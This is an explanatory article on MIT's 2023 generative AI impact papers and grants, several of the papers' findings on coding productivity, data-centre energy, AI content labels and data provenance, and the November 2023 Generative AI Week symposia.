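# MIT's 2023 generative AI impact papers and Generative AI Week, and how they led to the 2025 consortium

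## What did MIT ask its faculty to write in 2023, and how were the papers chosen and paid for?

In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began writing the generative AI impact papers, a set of short papers about what generative AI might do to society. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and then produces new text, images, code, sound or designs. MIT's president and provost commissioned the papers in two rounds, with small grants to 43 teams. In November 2023, MIT also held Generative AI Week, a series of symposia on the same subject. MIT later named both efforts as origins of the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, a partnership with companies that it launched in February 2025.

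OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the release brought generative AI to wide public notice, as Turner Lee, Yaraghi and colleagues (2023) observed in *Around the halls*. By June 2023 they were already discussing how governments should regulate it. Universities also had reasons to act quickly, because students could hand their essays and problem sets to a chatbot, and researchers could use related software to write code or propose new molecules.

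Sally Kornbluth became MIT's president in January 2023, after more than eight years as provost of Duke University. Cynthia Barnhart was MIT's provost, its senior academic officer, from 2022 to 2025. In her inaugural address on 1 May, according to MIT News' *Join us in something important and new*, Kornbluth imagined what MIT's people might have achieved by 2033, including helping humanity "come to grips with the tectonic forces of artificial intelligence". She listed many other hopes and spent far more of the speech on climate change. Ten weeks later, she and Barnhart quoted the same words in a call for proposals and described this as something MIT "must" do.

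### The first round

In their *Call for proposals* of 13 July 2023, Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) offered to pay faculty members and other lead researchers, alone or in groups, to write ten-page "impact papers" setting out "effective roadmaps, policy recommendations, and calls for action". The intended readers were industry leaders, other universities, policymakers and the public. The suggested topics ranged from materials for climate technology to school teaching and the future of customer-care jobs.

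To apply, a team only had to send a one-page abstract and a brief budget request by 15 August, asking for between $50,000 and $100,000. Kornbluth and Barnhart planned to announce decisions on 1 September and wanted finished papers by 15 November, which would have left the winners about eleven weeks to write.

MIT received 75 proposals. According to MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*, a committee of 19 faculty members from a dozen departments reviewed them, with three members first reading each proposal. Four professors then made the final recommendations: the philosopher Caspar Hare, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, and the dean and deputy dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, Dan Huttenlocher and Asu Ozdaglar. In September MIT announced 27 winners from all five of its schools and the college.

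The winning proposals covered varied subjects. Sherry Turkle proposed to write about "artificial intimacy", or what happens to people who confide in machines, and Tod Machover about musical discovery. One group planned a field experiment with Microsoft to test whether an AI coding assistant makes programmers more productive. A ten-person team addressed the gap between designing a chemical with AI and making it. Eleven of the 27 projects had at least one author from the School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences.

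The call for papers listed topics and encouraged multidisciplinary teams but contained no scoring criteria, so it is less clear how the committee weighed one abstract against another. *Kornbluth administration provides seed fund for Artificial Intelligence research*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that the committee gave priority to submissions with implications "beyond the technology sphere". But that phrase comes from the MIT News announcement, where it introduces the count of humanities and social science authors among the winners, so it describes the result of the selection.

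Some of the people who helped run the scheme also led projects it funded. Ozdaglar, one of the four final recommenders, was a named leader of two winning projects, one on AI education and one on misinformation. Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering, advised on the planning of the programme and co-led a winning project on AI's climate footprint. The announcement contains nothing about recusal. The overlap is weak evidence of favouritism, since a university that asks its AI experts to judge AI proposals will often find their own work among them, and a committee of 19 has enough members to replace a colleague who has a conflict. Still, outsiders can't check how the committee dealt with it.

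Between July and September, MIT cut the top grant from $100,000 to $70,000 and moved the deadline for papers back a month, to 15 December. It gave no reason for either change. The most likely explanation for the smaller grants is the number of good proposals. Funding 27 awards could have cost up to $2.7 million at the original maximum, compared with $1.89 million at the new one.

Even the later deadline was tight. On 13 December, two days before it, Bourg, Sardis and Stalberg (2023) presented the project for which MIT's libraries had won a grant, in *Generative AI and Research Integrity*, and the first of their next steps was "Complete the paper". They also listed many possible uses for AI in scholarly publishing, including reducing the load on peer reviewers.

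The grants of $50,000 or more were seed money, meant to help researchers begin new work as well as write a ten-page paper. Kornbluth described the impact papers as "basically, proposals to pursue intensive research", and committee members saw them as the start of much longer lines of work. This matters for judging the results, because the programme funded both findings and roadmaps for research that somebody may do later, and called them all impact papers.

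### The second round and the total bill

Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) opened a second round on 24 October with *New call for proposals*, before any of the first papers were due. They wrote that the response to the first call had gone "beyond anything we could have predicted". They again asked for a one-page abstract leading to a ten-page paper, and again offered grants of $50,000 to $70,000. This time they particularly wanted teams working on generative AI in education, scientific discovery, or design and creativity, and asked the heads of schools, departments and laboratories to help form these teams.

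They also excluded anyone who had been part of a winning first-round proposal, with at least one exception. Alex Pentland co-led two first-round projects, and MIT News' *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars studying the impact* lists him as a co-leader of a project on privacy. No other project leader on the first list is on the second, so the exclusion generally served its purpose of spreading the money to new people.

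Abstracts were due on 18 December, and MIT received 53. The same faculty committee chose 16. Kornbluth and Barnhart had planned to tell applicants by 19 January 2024, but MIT made the awards public only in March. The papers were due on 15 May. Their subjects included AI-generated art, drug discovery, live music, negotiation, textile engineering based on lace, and support for older people.

MIT published the number of awards and the range of grant sizes, but not the total amount. The last two rows below are calculated from those figures.

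| | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 75 | 53 | 128 |
| Awards | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Share of proposals funded | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| Implied cost at $50,000–70,000 each | $1.35–1.89 million | $0.80–1.12 million | $2.15–3.01 million |

About one proposal in three won money, a high rate for a competition. However, entering required only a one-page abstract, which invites speculative bids. Grants probably totalled between $2.2 million and $3.0 million, not counting staff time, the committee's hours and the cost of publication.

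Some of that money came from Thomas Tull, an investor who sat on the advisory council of MIT's dean of engineering and had earlier been an "innovation scholar" at the engineering school. He contributed to both rounds, but MIT News does not give the size of his gift. He said he gave because he was dissatisfied with the public debate about AI, which he thought was full of "endless speculation". He wanted to pay good researchers to "facilitate a meaningful public discourse on this topic" and, ideally, to influence how people use the technology. These aims were close to what Kornbluth and Barnhart had asked for in July.

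### Publishing before peer review

MIT Press published the papers in a free, open-access volume, *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI: From Novel Chemicals to Opera*. It used MIT Open Publishing Services, which MIT Libraries' *News from MIT Press* (2024) describes as an MIT-branded hosting and publishing operation for scholars. The press's scholarly books and journal articles usually go through peer review, in which independent specialists examine a manuscript and can demand changes or advise against publication, but the impact papers did not.

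On 28 March 2024, Kornbluth (2024) released the first round of papers as preprints in *AI Impact Papers*. "Selected MIT experts" had read them, she wrote, but none had been through formal peer review. She called early release an "unusual step" and justified it by the size of the technology's effects and the speed of the field. A paper about the chatbots of autumn 2023 could be out of date by the time a journal published it. In her introduction to the volume, she hoped the papers would "serve as a springboard for further research, study and conversation".

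Twenty-seven teams won first-round grants, but Brown, in *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan*, counted only 25 papers when the collection opened, and The Tech also reported 25 first-round preprints. Neither article identifies the two projects without papers. Comparing titles is little help because several teams renamed their work. "Direct Democracy and Generative AI" became "Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms", for example. Lateness seems the likeliest reason for the gap, given the deadlines, but a merger of two papers or a withdrawal is also possible. Even so, 25 out of 27 is a good rate of delivery for a programme that gave people about three months.

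The second round is harder to count. At least three of its 16 projects led to papers in the collection:

- Jones, Gupta and Ritchie (2024), in *Visual Artists, Technological Shock, and Generative AI*, published on 28 August 2024.
- Williams, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *People-Powered Gen AI*, wrote about how city governments might use the technology to consult residents.
- Roger Levy and his co-authors contributed "The Science of Language in the Era of Generative AI", which the Stanford Psychology Podcast's *Roger Levy* (2025) discusses and links to.

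A fourth project, Michael Cusumano's on generative AI as a platform for other software, also produced a paper. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a new platform for applications development* summarises the paper without identifying it as part of the collection. MIT has not published a total for the round, and three is a minimum. Adding those three to the 25 gives at least 28 papers from 43 grants, and the true number is probably higher.

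The first preprints appeared less than eight months after the first abstracts, and this speed got the papers in front of readers. Two days after Kornbluth's letter, Price (2024), in *Preprints of Generative AI Impact Papers*, passed the news on to librarians, and the University of British Columbia pointed visitors to its generative AI website towards the volume. The best example is from Boston, where the city government posted a pre-publication copy of the paper by Williams and colleagues on its website in July 2024. City officials were the sort of reader the programme was for.

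None of this measures how many people read the collection. The impact report from MIT Press (2025) lists 705,000 reads near its entry on the volume, but the number appears beside a count of libraries and a quotation about a different open-access programme, so it probably refers to that programme.

Because the process was fast, the papers received little checking. MIT chose the projects, arranged the funding, picked the expert readers and published the results, so no step required approval from anyone outside the institute. Small errors got through. For example, the paper by Jones and colleagues went online with a note in its first picture caption saying that the full credit was still to come. The error is trivial, but it suggests that nobody read the final text carefully.

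The absence of review matters much more for papers that report experiments, because readers must take more on trust. An informed reader can directly dispute the reasoning in an essay on how painters responded to photography or a set of recommendations for city halls, since it is all on the page. Ghassemi and her co-authors (2024) reported in *Generative AI in the era of 'alternative facts'* that explanations written by a language model improved people's accuracy at judging the reliability of news by up to 47.6%. Someone needs to check the sample, the comparison group and the meaning of "up to" before a policymaker relies on that number. The team studying AI coding assistants cautioned that its results were preliminary and that it was still collecting data.

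A later case illustrates a risk of unreviewed work. In May 2025, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the institute asked a preprint server to withdraw a paper on AI and scientific discovery that had been public since November 2024. MIT had carried out a confidential review after people raised concerns about the integrity of the research. Peer review might not have caught the problem either, since reviewers usually take an author's data on trust. The paper was unrelated to the impact papers, and no comparable complaint about that collection has come to light.

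Kornbluth's bet looks reasonable for most of the collection, because the papers were mainly arguments and roadmaps on an urgent subject, and she labelled them honestly. The bet was riskier for the experimental papers, because people could repeat their numbers without the label, and whether those numbers held up depended on what the researchers did next.

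## What did the best-known impact papers find, and what became of them?

The 43 projects ranged widely, as the collection's subtitle, *From Novel Chemicals to Opera*, suggests. Teams proposed papers on financial advice, job applications, school teaching, physics and city government. According to Brown, one group compared generative AI with older, narrower kinds of AI in hospitals to learn where each might work best. Jones and colleagues argued that image generators produce pastiche because most of their training images are photographic, representational and Western. They feared this would discourage artists from inventing new forms, and asked for more inclusive training collections.

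Judging by the titles MIT News published, about 13 of the 43 projects dealt mainly with a risk from AI. Four were about work and inequality, three about misinformation or the difficulty of recognising AI output, three about reliability, two about data and privacy, and one about the environment. This count is a matter of judgment and could easily include Turkle's project on artificial intimacy. No title mentions people losing control of AI systems, or alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The closest is probably "Robust and Reliable Systems for Generative AI", which MIT News listed in the second round. Jones and colleagues mentioned warnings of human extinction only in passing and called them hyperbolic.

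Four of the best-known papers took up the more familiar worries about work, the environment, misinformation and data.

### GitHub Copilot and programmers' output

The March 2024 paper *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* previewed two experiments on GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The experiments involved 1,974 developers at Microsoft and the consulting company Accenture, each of which gave a random group access to Copilot. The researchers counted pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. At Microsoft, Copilot raised a developer's weekly number of completed pull requests by between 12.92% and 21.83%, depending on the method of analysis. At Accenture the rise was smaller, between 7.51% and 8.69%. These estimates were imprecise, and they reached statistical significance only when the researchers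 gave more weight to periods in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

The full study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), added a third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, and estimated that Copilot users completed 26.08% more pull requests. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true effect from about 6% to 46%. *Management Science* has since published the paper with the same estimate.

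| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Start of trial | September 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Who got Copilot | A random half; the rest from April 2023 | A random 61%; the rest from December 2023 | Everyone, in random order over about six weeks |
| Estimated rise in pull requests | 27.4% | 17.9% | 54.0% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |

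The three samples add up to 5,120 developers, but Cui and colleagues report 4,867, presumably because they left some developers out of the analysis.

Many developers ignored the offer, which was the main difficulty. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but by April the developers who hadn't been invited had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access too. Microsoft ended the trial early and gave them access. For most of the experiment's eight months, then, both groups worked largely without Copilot.

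Cui and colleagues compared everyone a company had invited to use Copilot with everyone it hadn't, because keen programmers may be more likely to try a new tool, which would have made a comparison of users with non-users misleading. They then divided the difference in output by the difference in use. Suppose an invitation raises the share of people using Copilot by 40 percentage points, and the invited group submits 10% more pull requests. If the invitation affects output only by getting people to use Copilot, the effect on those people is 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%. The division also magnifies chance differences, especially when take-up is low. The estimate applies only to developers who used Copilot because they were invited.

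The output figures were also erratic. Developers submitted at least one pull request in only 37% of the weeks observed at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture. To combine the three companies' results, Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by one over the square of its standard error. Microsoft therefore accounts for about 64% of the combined 26% estimate and the manufacturer for only 6%, although the manufacturer had most of the developers.

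A fourth trial, also at Accenture, collapsed when a layoff hit 42% of the participants. Including its incomplete data lowers the combined estimate slightly, to 21.34%. The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%, while at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. Less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it.

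The study warrants some caution because two of its co-authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and because the team registered it after the trials had begun. Registering a plan beforehand would have limited the team's freedom to choose how to analyse the results. Still, randomised trials in real workplaces were rare at the time, and the team reported the study's weaknesses in detail.

In both versions of the full study, Demirer and his MIT colleague Tobias Salz thank the "MIT GenAI initiative" for funding, which links the seed grant to a journal article. But the companies ran the experiments themselves, and Microsoft's had ended three months before Kornbluth and Barnhart issued their call. The grant therefore supported research that was already under way.

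Copilot in 2022 and 2023 mostly completed lines of code, while newer tools can carry out whole tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through several generations of these tools. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that app stores also gained new apps without a matching rise in downloads.

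Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because they still have to review code, test it and decide what to release. Their study is observational, so part of the measured effect could come from developers who adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. They tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Even if the effect sizes are somewhat off, the pattern suggests that the earlier finding of 26% more pull requests may mean a much smaller increase in finished software, because a pull request comes in the middle of the process.

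### Energy use and efficiency

Bashir, Donti and colleagues (2024), in *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*, argued that more efficient computing won't by itself reduce the energy AI consumes. If better chips and software halve the energy each task needs, but lower costs and wider access triple the number of tasks, total energy use rises by 50%. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the saving.

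The historical data only partly support this argument. Bashir and colleagues cited estimates that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2010 and 204 TWh in 2018, while their capacity grew sixfold, so efficiency nearly kept up with demand for eight years. Consumption reached 460 TWh in 2022, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which forecast between 620 and 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a central case of just over 800. Some of the apparent jump after 2018 may come from comparing two sets of estimates, as Bashir and colleagues noted that historical figures vary widely.

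Newer figures are lower than that forecast. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and projects about 950 TWh for 2030. If consumption grew another 17% in 2026, it would reach roughly 570 TWh, below the bottom of the older range. The comparison is rough because the older forecast also accounted for cryptocurrency trends and may have covered more facilities.

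Bashir and colleagues look right so far about the mechanism. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% in 2025. People have moved on to video generation, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. It is harder to say how much of this growth was caused by efficiency, because models also became more useful, and that alone would have attracted more users.

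Bashir and colleagues proposed weighing the benefits of each use of AI against all its drawbacks. Their framework builds on life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. An analyst first decides what to compare and which effects to include, then describes what people did before AI, and finally collects data on both the earlier practice and the use of AI.

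One paper sketched a way to compare the benefits and harms of using generative AI for web search. It compares an ordinary Google search with a search by a hypothetical AI model running on specialised chips, using the result of a single search as the unit. The analyst counts the electricity and water each search uses and the carbon it emits, plus a share of the amounts from training the model and making the hardware. To measure the benefits, the analyst can compare the answers from the same number of searches, or count how many searches a person needs to reach an answer of a given quality. The analyst also considers wider effects, such as lost jobs and competition for electricity.

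Bashir and colleagues didn't provide figures, and they wrote that a complete framework was beyond the scope of their paper. Their strongest point is that judging AI's footprint requires a baseline, since a query that replaces an hour of driving has a different net effect from one that replaces nothing. The weak point is that benefits such as better answers or faster research can't be measured in tonnes of carbon, so whoever chooses the conversion will largely determine the result. Companies also hold most of the necessary data and have little reason to release it.

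The paper reached general readers through MIT's news office. Zewe (2025), in *Explained*, interviewed two of its authors and repeated several of its figures, but distorted some. Bashir and colleagues had reported that data-centre capacity under construction in North America rose from 2,688 to 5,341 megawatts during 2023. Zewe presented these figures as the power requirements of the region's data centres. He also wrote that consumption would approach 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, which was the top of the forecast, and omitted the central case of about 800.

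### Labels on AI-generated content

David Rand and Adam Berinsky led the project on labelling. Its policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), is dated 28 November, the opening day of Generative AI Week. The brief begins with the purpose of labels, which lawmakers often overlook. One goal is to tell viewers how a picture, video or text was made, and another is to stop content from misleading people, whether or not AI was involved. These goals can conflict in practice. A harmless AI-generated landscape needs a label only under the first goal, while a genuine photograph with a false caption needs one only under the second.

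The brief reported little direct evidence on AI labels and drew mostly on studies of fact-checkers' warnings. The team was already gathering its own evidence on AI labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS Nexus*, reported two experiments with 7,579 Americans. The MIT Generative AI Impact Awards and another MIT grant funded the work.

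Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police during an arrest. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated whether the event had happened. The first experiment, in October 2023, tested the labels "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False". The second, in December, separated statements about how an image was made from warnings that it could mislead people.

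All the labels made people more sceptical, lowering belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A shift of that size would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to around its 40th percentile. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated". In the second, a label that combined the AI disclosure with the warning lowered belief by 0.34.

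People's stated willingness to share, however, fell by only 0.04 standard deviations with the "AI-Generated" label in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. Wittenberg and colleagues pointed out that this label is the closest to what several large platforms use. It may be fine for a platform that only wants to inform its users, but one that wants to slow the spread of fakes probably needs a label that warns of deception.

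The experiments measured what people said they would do after seeing a single post, and every image was misleading. They can't show how a label affects trust in an AI-generated image that isn't misleading, or whether users will stop noticing labels after seeing many of them. People may also mistake unlabelled fakes for real photographs once they expect fakes to be labelled.

Later research found that labels had less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost everyone believed the labels,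 but the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share.

Most of the disagreement with the MIT experiments comes from differences in what each group measured. A photograph persuades because viewers think a camera recorded something, so learning that AI made it removes the evidence. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a policy article seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy, which fits this explanation. Its result on accuracy conflicts with that of Gallegos and colleagues, possibly because the messages or samples differed. A law that requires AI labels is therefore more likely to protect people from fake events than from persuasive arguments.

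### Records of where training data came from

Labels depend on someone knowing where content came from, and companies face the same problem when they collect material to train AI. MIT originally funded a project on "Auditing Data Provenance for Large Language Models", led by Deb Roy and Alex Pentland, which became a broader argument about missing records. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the data behind foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies use to build chatbots and other products.

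Developers gather this training data from so many places, and document it so poorly, that they often can't tell whether an item is what it appears to be (authenticity), whether the people who made it or appear in it agreed to its use (consent), or where it came from and what has happened to it since (provenance). Without better records, a developer who wants to honour a writer's refusal may be unable to find the writer's work among billions of documents. Regulators who demand transparency face the same lack of documentation.

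Longpre and colleagues reviewed the existing tools for tracing authenticity, consent and documentation, found them inadequate, and called for universal data provenance standards. The version they released in April 2024 sets out what policymakers, developers and creators could each do to bring these about. With a common standard, a photographer could attach a record of origin and permissions to a picture, and anyone who later collected the picture could read that record instead of guessing from the website where they found it.

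The proposal is sensible, but its success depends mainly on whether developers adopt it. A developer facing copyright claims may prefer not to keep a precise list of what it copied. Standards also do little for the enormous collections companies have already assembled, because nobody can easily recover permissions that were never recorded. Both objections suggest that voluntary standards would need backing from law or large customers.

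### Were the papers widely cited?

Citations are hard to count because readers may cite an impact paper, a later version or a separate study by the same people. The Copilot work is the clearest case. In a follow-up study, Demirer and colleagues check their estimates for code completion against the later article by Cui and colleagues, which two of them co-wrote, and cite that article instead of the March 2024 preview. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, also covered the later version. Quartz (2026) covered the follow-up, reporting that newer tools produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. The follow-up's listed funders don't include the MIT programme.

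Zewe's article draws directly on the original climate paper, though it comes from MIT's own news office. The labelling brief led to a journal article by the same team, but citations of that article would be evidence of interest in the experiments more than in the brief. Citations of the data paper's April 2024 version likewise need to be counted separately from citations of the version in MIT's collection.

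These are individual uses, mostly by MIT or the researchers themselves, so they don't establish that outsiders cited the work widely. Without dated citation counts for each version, wide citation can't be confirmed for any of the four papers. It is most plausible for the Copilot study, an early randomised trial on a question many economists were asking, but much of that credit would belong to the later article and to experiments the companies ran.

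## What happened at Generative AI Week?

MIT held Generative AI Week from 28 to 30 November 2023, while the first-round teams were still writing their papers. Kornbluth (2023) announced it to the MIT community on 31 October in *Inviting you to MIT Generative AI Week*. She wanted to show what MIT's researchers had learned and to encourage "open dialogue about the implications and possibilities of generative AI". She also wrote that MIT had a special responsibility to help society understand the technology, contain its risks and use it for good.

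The programme consisted of a full-day symposium, four half-day symposia on particular fields, and a film screening. MIT's recap of the week lists the chairs, all of them MIT professors.

| When | Event | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November, all day | Generative AI: Shaping the Future | Daniela Rus, with Cynthia Breazeal and Sertac Karaman |
| 28 November, end of the day | Screening of *Another Body* | None listed |
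| 29 November, morning | Education | Cynthia Breazeal and Christopher Capozzola |
| 29 November, afternoon | Health of people and the planet | Raffaele Ferrari, Polina Golland, Amy Keating and Elsa Olivetti |
| 30 November, morning | Creativity | Dava Newman and John Ochsendorf |
| 30 November, afternoon | Impact on commerce | Vivek Farias and Simon Johnson |

People had to register by 13 November and rank the half-day symposia they wanted to attend, because those rooms were small. MIT planned to record the sessions but not stream them live, according to *MIT Generative AI Week* (2023), a notice from its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). MIT's *Journey to the future of generative AI* (2023) also invited reporters. Hundreds of people from universities and industry filled Kresge Auditorium on the opening day.

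### The opening symposium

Kornbluth opened the first day by describing projects that already used generative AI for good causes, including work to help underserved students by the Axim Collaborative, an online education venture started by MIT and Harvard. MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?* reported that she hoped the week would produce "collaborative collisions" among attendees. She also said academics, policymakers and companies would have to work together to bring the technology into use safely. The article doesn't mention any proposal for an organisation to do this.

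Rus, who directs CSAIL, said generative AI had blurred the line between science fiction and reality, and the organisers included science fiction in the programme. Joshua Bennett, a literature professor, read a poem he had written for the occasion about watching *Star Trek* with his father. Later, a student introduced a discussion of the future of AI by reading from *Metropolis*, a 1925 science fiction novel.

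The panel on foundations consisted of three computer scientists, Jacob Andreas, Antonio Torralba and Armando Solar-Lezama, and the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko, who talked about using methods from psychology to study AI models. The panel discussed building systems that could use senses such as touch and smell, since most research had focused on language and images. The members also thought researchers should talk more with policymakers and the public.

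In the afternoon, the media artist Refik Anadol showed how his studio turns large collections of data into moving images. MIT News' *Pushing the frontiers of art and technology with generative AI* describes three of his projects. In one, he used about 100 million pictures of coral reefs to generate shifting images of coral and draw attention to climate change. In another, he projected patterns driven by live climate data onto Casa Batlló, Antoni Gaudí's building in Barcelona. The third was an exhibition prompted by his uncle's Alzheimer's disease and made from brain recordings, used with the patients' permission.

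Anadol deliberately uses hallucinations, the invented output that computer scientists usually try to get rid of. His talk is a counterexample to Jones and colleagues' worry that image generators lead artists into pastiche. He avoids part of that problem by choosing his own data instead of using what a company has collected. But few artists can assemble 100 million images, so his success is weak evidence of what a painter with an ordinary subscription could do.

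Other afternoon speakers discussed applications in transport, manufacturing, health care, finance and music. Cathy Wu, an engineer who studies transport, said generative AI could create artificial data about rare events on the road, which developers could use to prepare self-driving cars for them. It might also improve traffic models and zoning rules. She called it a powerful addition to the existing tools, but said "generative AI by itself will not move the needle" on old problems.

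Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the later impact paper on AI explanations of news, showed that some models recommended jail for African Americans behaving violently and hospital for white people behaving the same way. She argued that the damage depends on how decision-makers use a model's advice. Aviation became safe without perfect machines, and she thought health care might too. However, engineers can usually see when an aircraft part fails, while a hospital may never notice a biased recommendation unless someone compares outcomes across groups.

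Under the heading of ethics and society, the economist Simon Johnson discussed the likely effects of generative AI on employment and how to steer its development in a more "pro-worker" direction, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Generative AI Ethics and Society* (2023). The symposium closed with a performance by the saxophonist Paul Winter.

### Rodney Brooks's case against overestimating AI

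Rodney Brooks gave the morning keynote and warned that "hype leads to hubris, and hubris leads to conceit, and conceit leads to failure." Brooks is a retired MIT professor who once directed CSAIL and co-founded the robotics companies iRobot and Robust.AI.

Brooks began by explaining how ChatGPT works. The model behind the 2022 version had 175 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and had learned from billions of pages of text which words tend to go together. It used those patterns to choose one word at a time, whereas a person writing a story, Brooks said, might think in whole phrases. He conceded that the results could be impressive, and showed a sonnet about robots that ChatGPT had written in Shakespeare's style, next to one of his own. He also accepted that researchers didn't fully understand how such models work, but argued that neither point meant the models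 were magic or could do anything.

Brooks thought enthusiasts and pessimists both overestimated the technology. The "conceit" he warned about was the belief that generative AI would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. "By itself, it is not," he said. He argued that no single technology had ever surpassed everything else.

He worried less about machines outsmarting people than about what people would do in their excitement:

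- Researchers might drop decades of good work that was close to a breakthrough.
- Venture capital firms might all chase the same high-margin products.
- A generation of engineers might forget that other kinds of software and AI exist.

The argument about wasted effort is stronger than the argument about limits because it holds even if generative AI turns out to be very capable. Money and talent can still crowd into one field too fast. Brooks kept returning to this argument. In *The Myth Buster*, a later interview, he compared AI researchers to five-year-olds all running to the ball in a soccer game, and feared they were abandoning "the hundred other things" that had been getting close to something good.

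Describing a model as a next-word predictor establishes little about what it can't do. The description covers the form of the output, one word at a time, but choosing a good next word in a proof or a computer program may require a lot of computation about what comes later. Brooks was less certain in print than on stage. His essay *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, from about the same time, discusses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. Outsiders think the room understands Chinese, but Searle argued that nobody inside does, and that computers are in the same position.

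In 2002 Brooks had answered that the person and the rules together could understand Chinese. He added that the example misled people because a person following the rules by hand would be billions of times too slow to seem intelligent. ChatGPT follows its rules at conversational speed, so by his old argument it ought to understand Chinese. He still didn't believe it did, because it had no experience of the physical world, and he admitted that his past and present views weren't coherent. He had also expected that a program without such experience could never use language so consistently. He wrote that this argument was now "challenged or broken" and that he didn't yet know how to fix it.

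No speaker seems to have answered Brooks directly. Solar-Lezama came closest to agreeing with him, warning of "digital snake oil", products that claim to do miraculous things and turn out to be harmful. Max Tegmark, a physicist known for his warnings about advanced AI, discussed AI's future with Rus, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and the computer scientist Dina Katabi. Unlike Brooks, he assumed that people might build "really powerful systems" that act for us in the world. He said we would no longer need to fear them if we could be sure they met the specifications we insisted on. If Brooks was right, the urgent job was to protect other research and resist bad products, whereas Tegmark's view made it urgent to find ways of verifying what an AI system will do.

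Evidence from 2026 partly supports Brooks's warning about overestimation and partly counts against it. Coding tools have advanced well beyond what ChatGPT could do in 2023, but Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose much less than coding activity. Brooks's claim about AGI is harder to test because it includes the qualifier "by itself," and developers now combine language models with other software and further training.

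### Education, health, creativity and commerce

Teachers had the most immediate problem, since their students were already using ChatGPT. The fullest written accounts of the education symposium are machine-generated summaries of MIT's videos, so the details below are less reliable than those from MIT's own reports. According to Summify's *GenAI + Education Welcome and Fireside Chat*, the speakers in the opening conversation argued that most people learn through their relationships with teachers and classmates, so they doubted that AI tutors could replace teaching. They compared these tutors with earlier attempts to replace textbooks with personalised videos. They also suggested thinking of cheating as "bypassing useful cognition", or skipping the mental work an assignment is supposed to make a student do.

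Summify's *GenAI + Education Reinvent Learning* recounts that two students then described opposite experiences. A graduate student worried that using ChatGPT to analyse case studies would keep her from learning what the exercise was meant to teach. A dyslexic undergraduate said AI, like text-to-speech software before it, let him concentrate on understanding. Both can be right, because in a course that teaches analysis, a chatbot defeats the purpose if it does the analysis but not if it helps a student read the material. Both asked professors to say clearly when students could use AI.

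The same session included a demonstration of Sparky, a software companion that Randi Williams, a doctoral student, designed to help schoolchildren with AI projects. It helps with code, gives feedback on ideas and prompts children to think about ethics. Anjali Sastry, a senior lecturer, pointed out that such tools are useless to people without a device or an internet connection, and said that getting the world's learners online would cost about a billion dollars a day.

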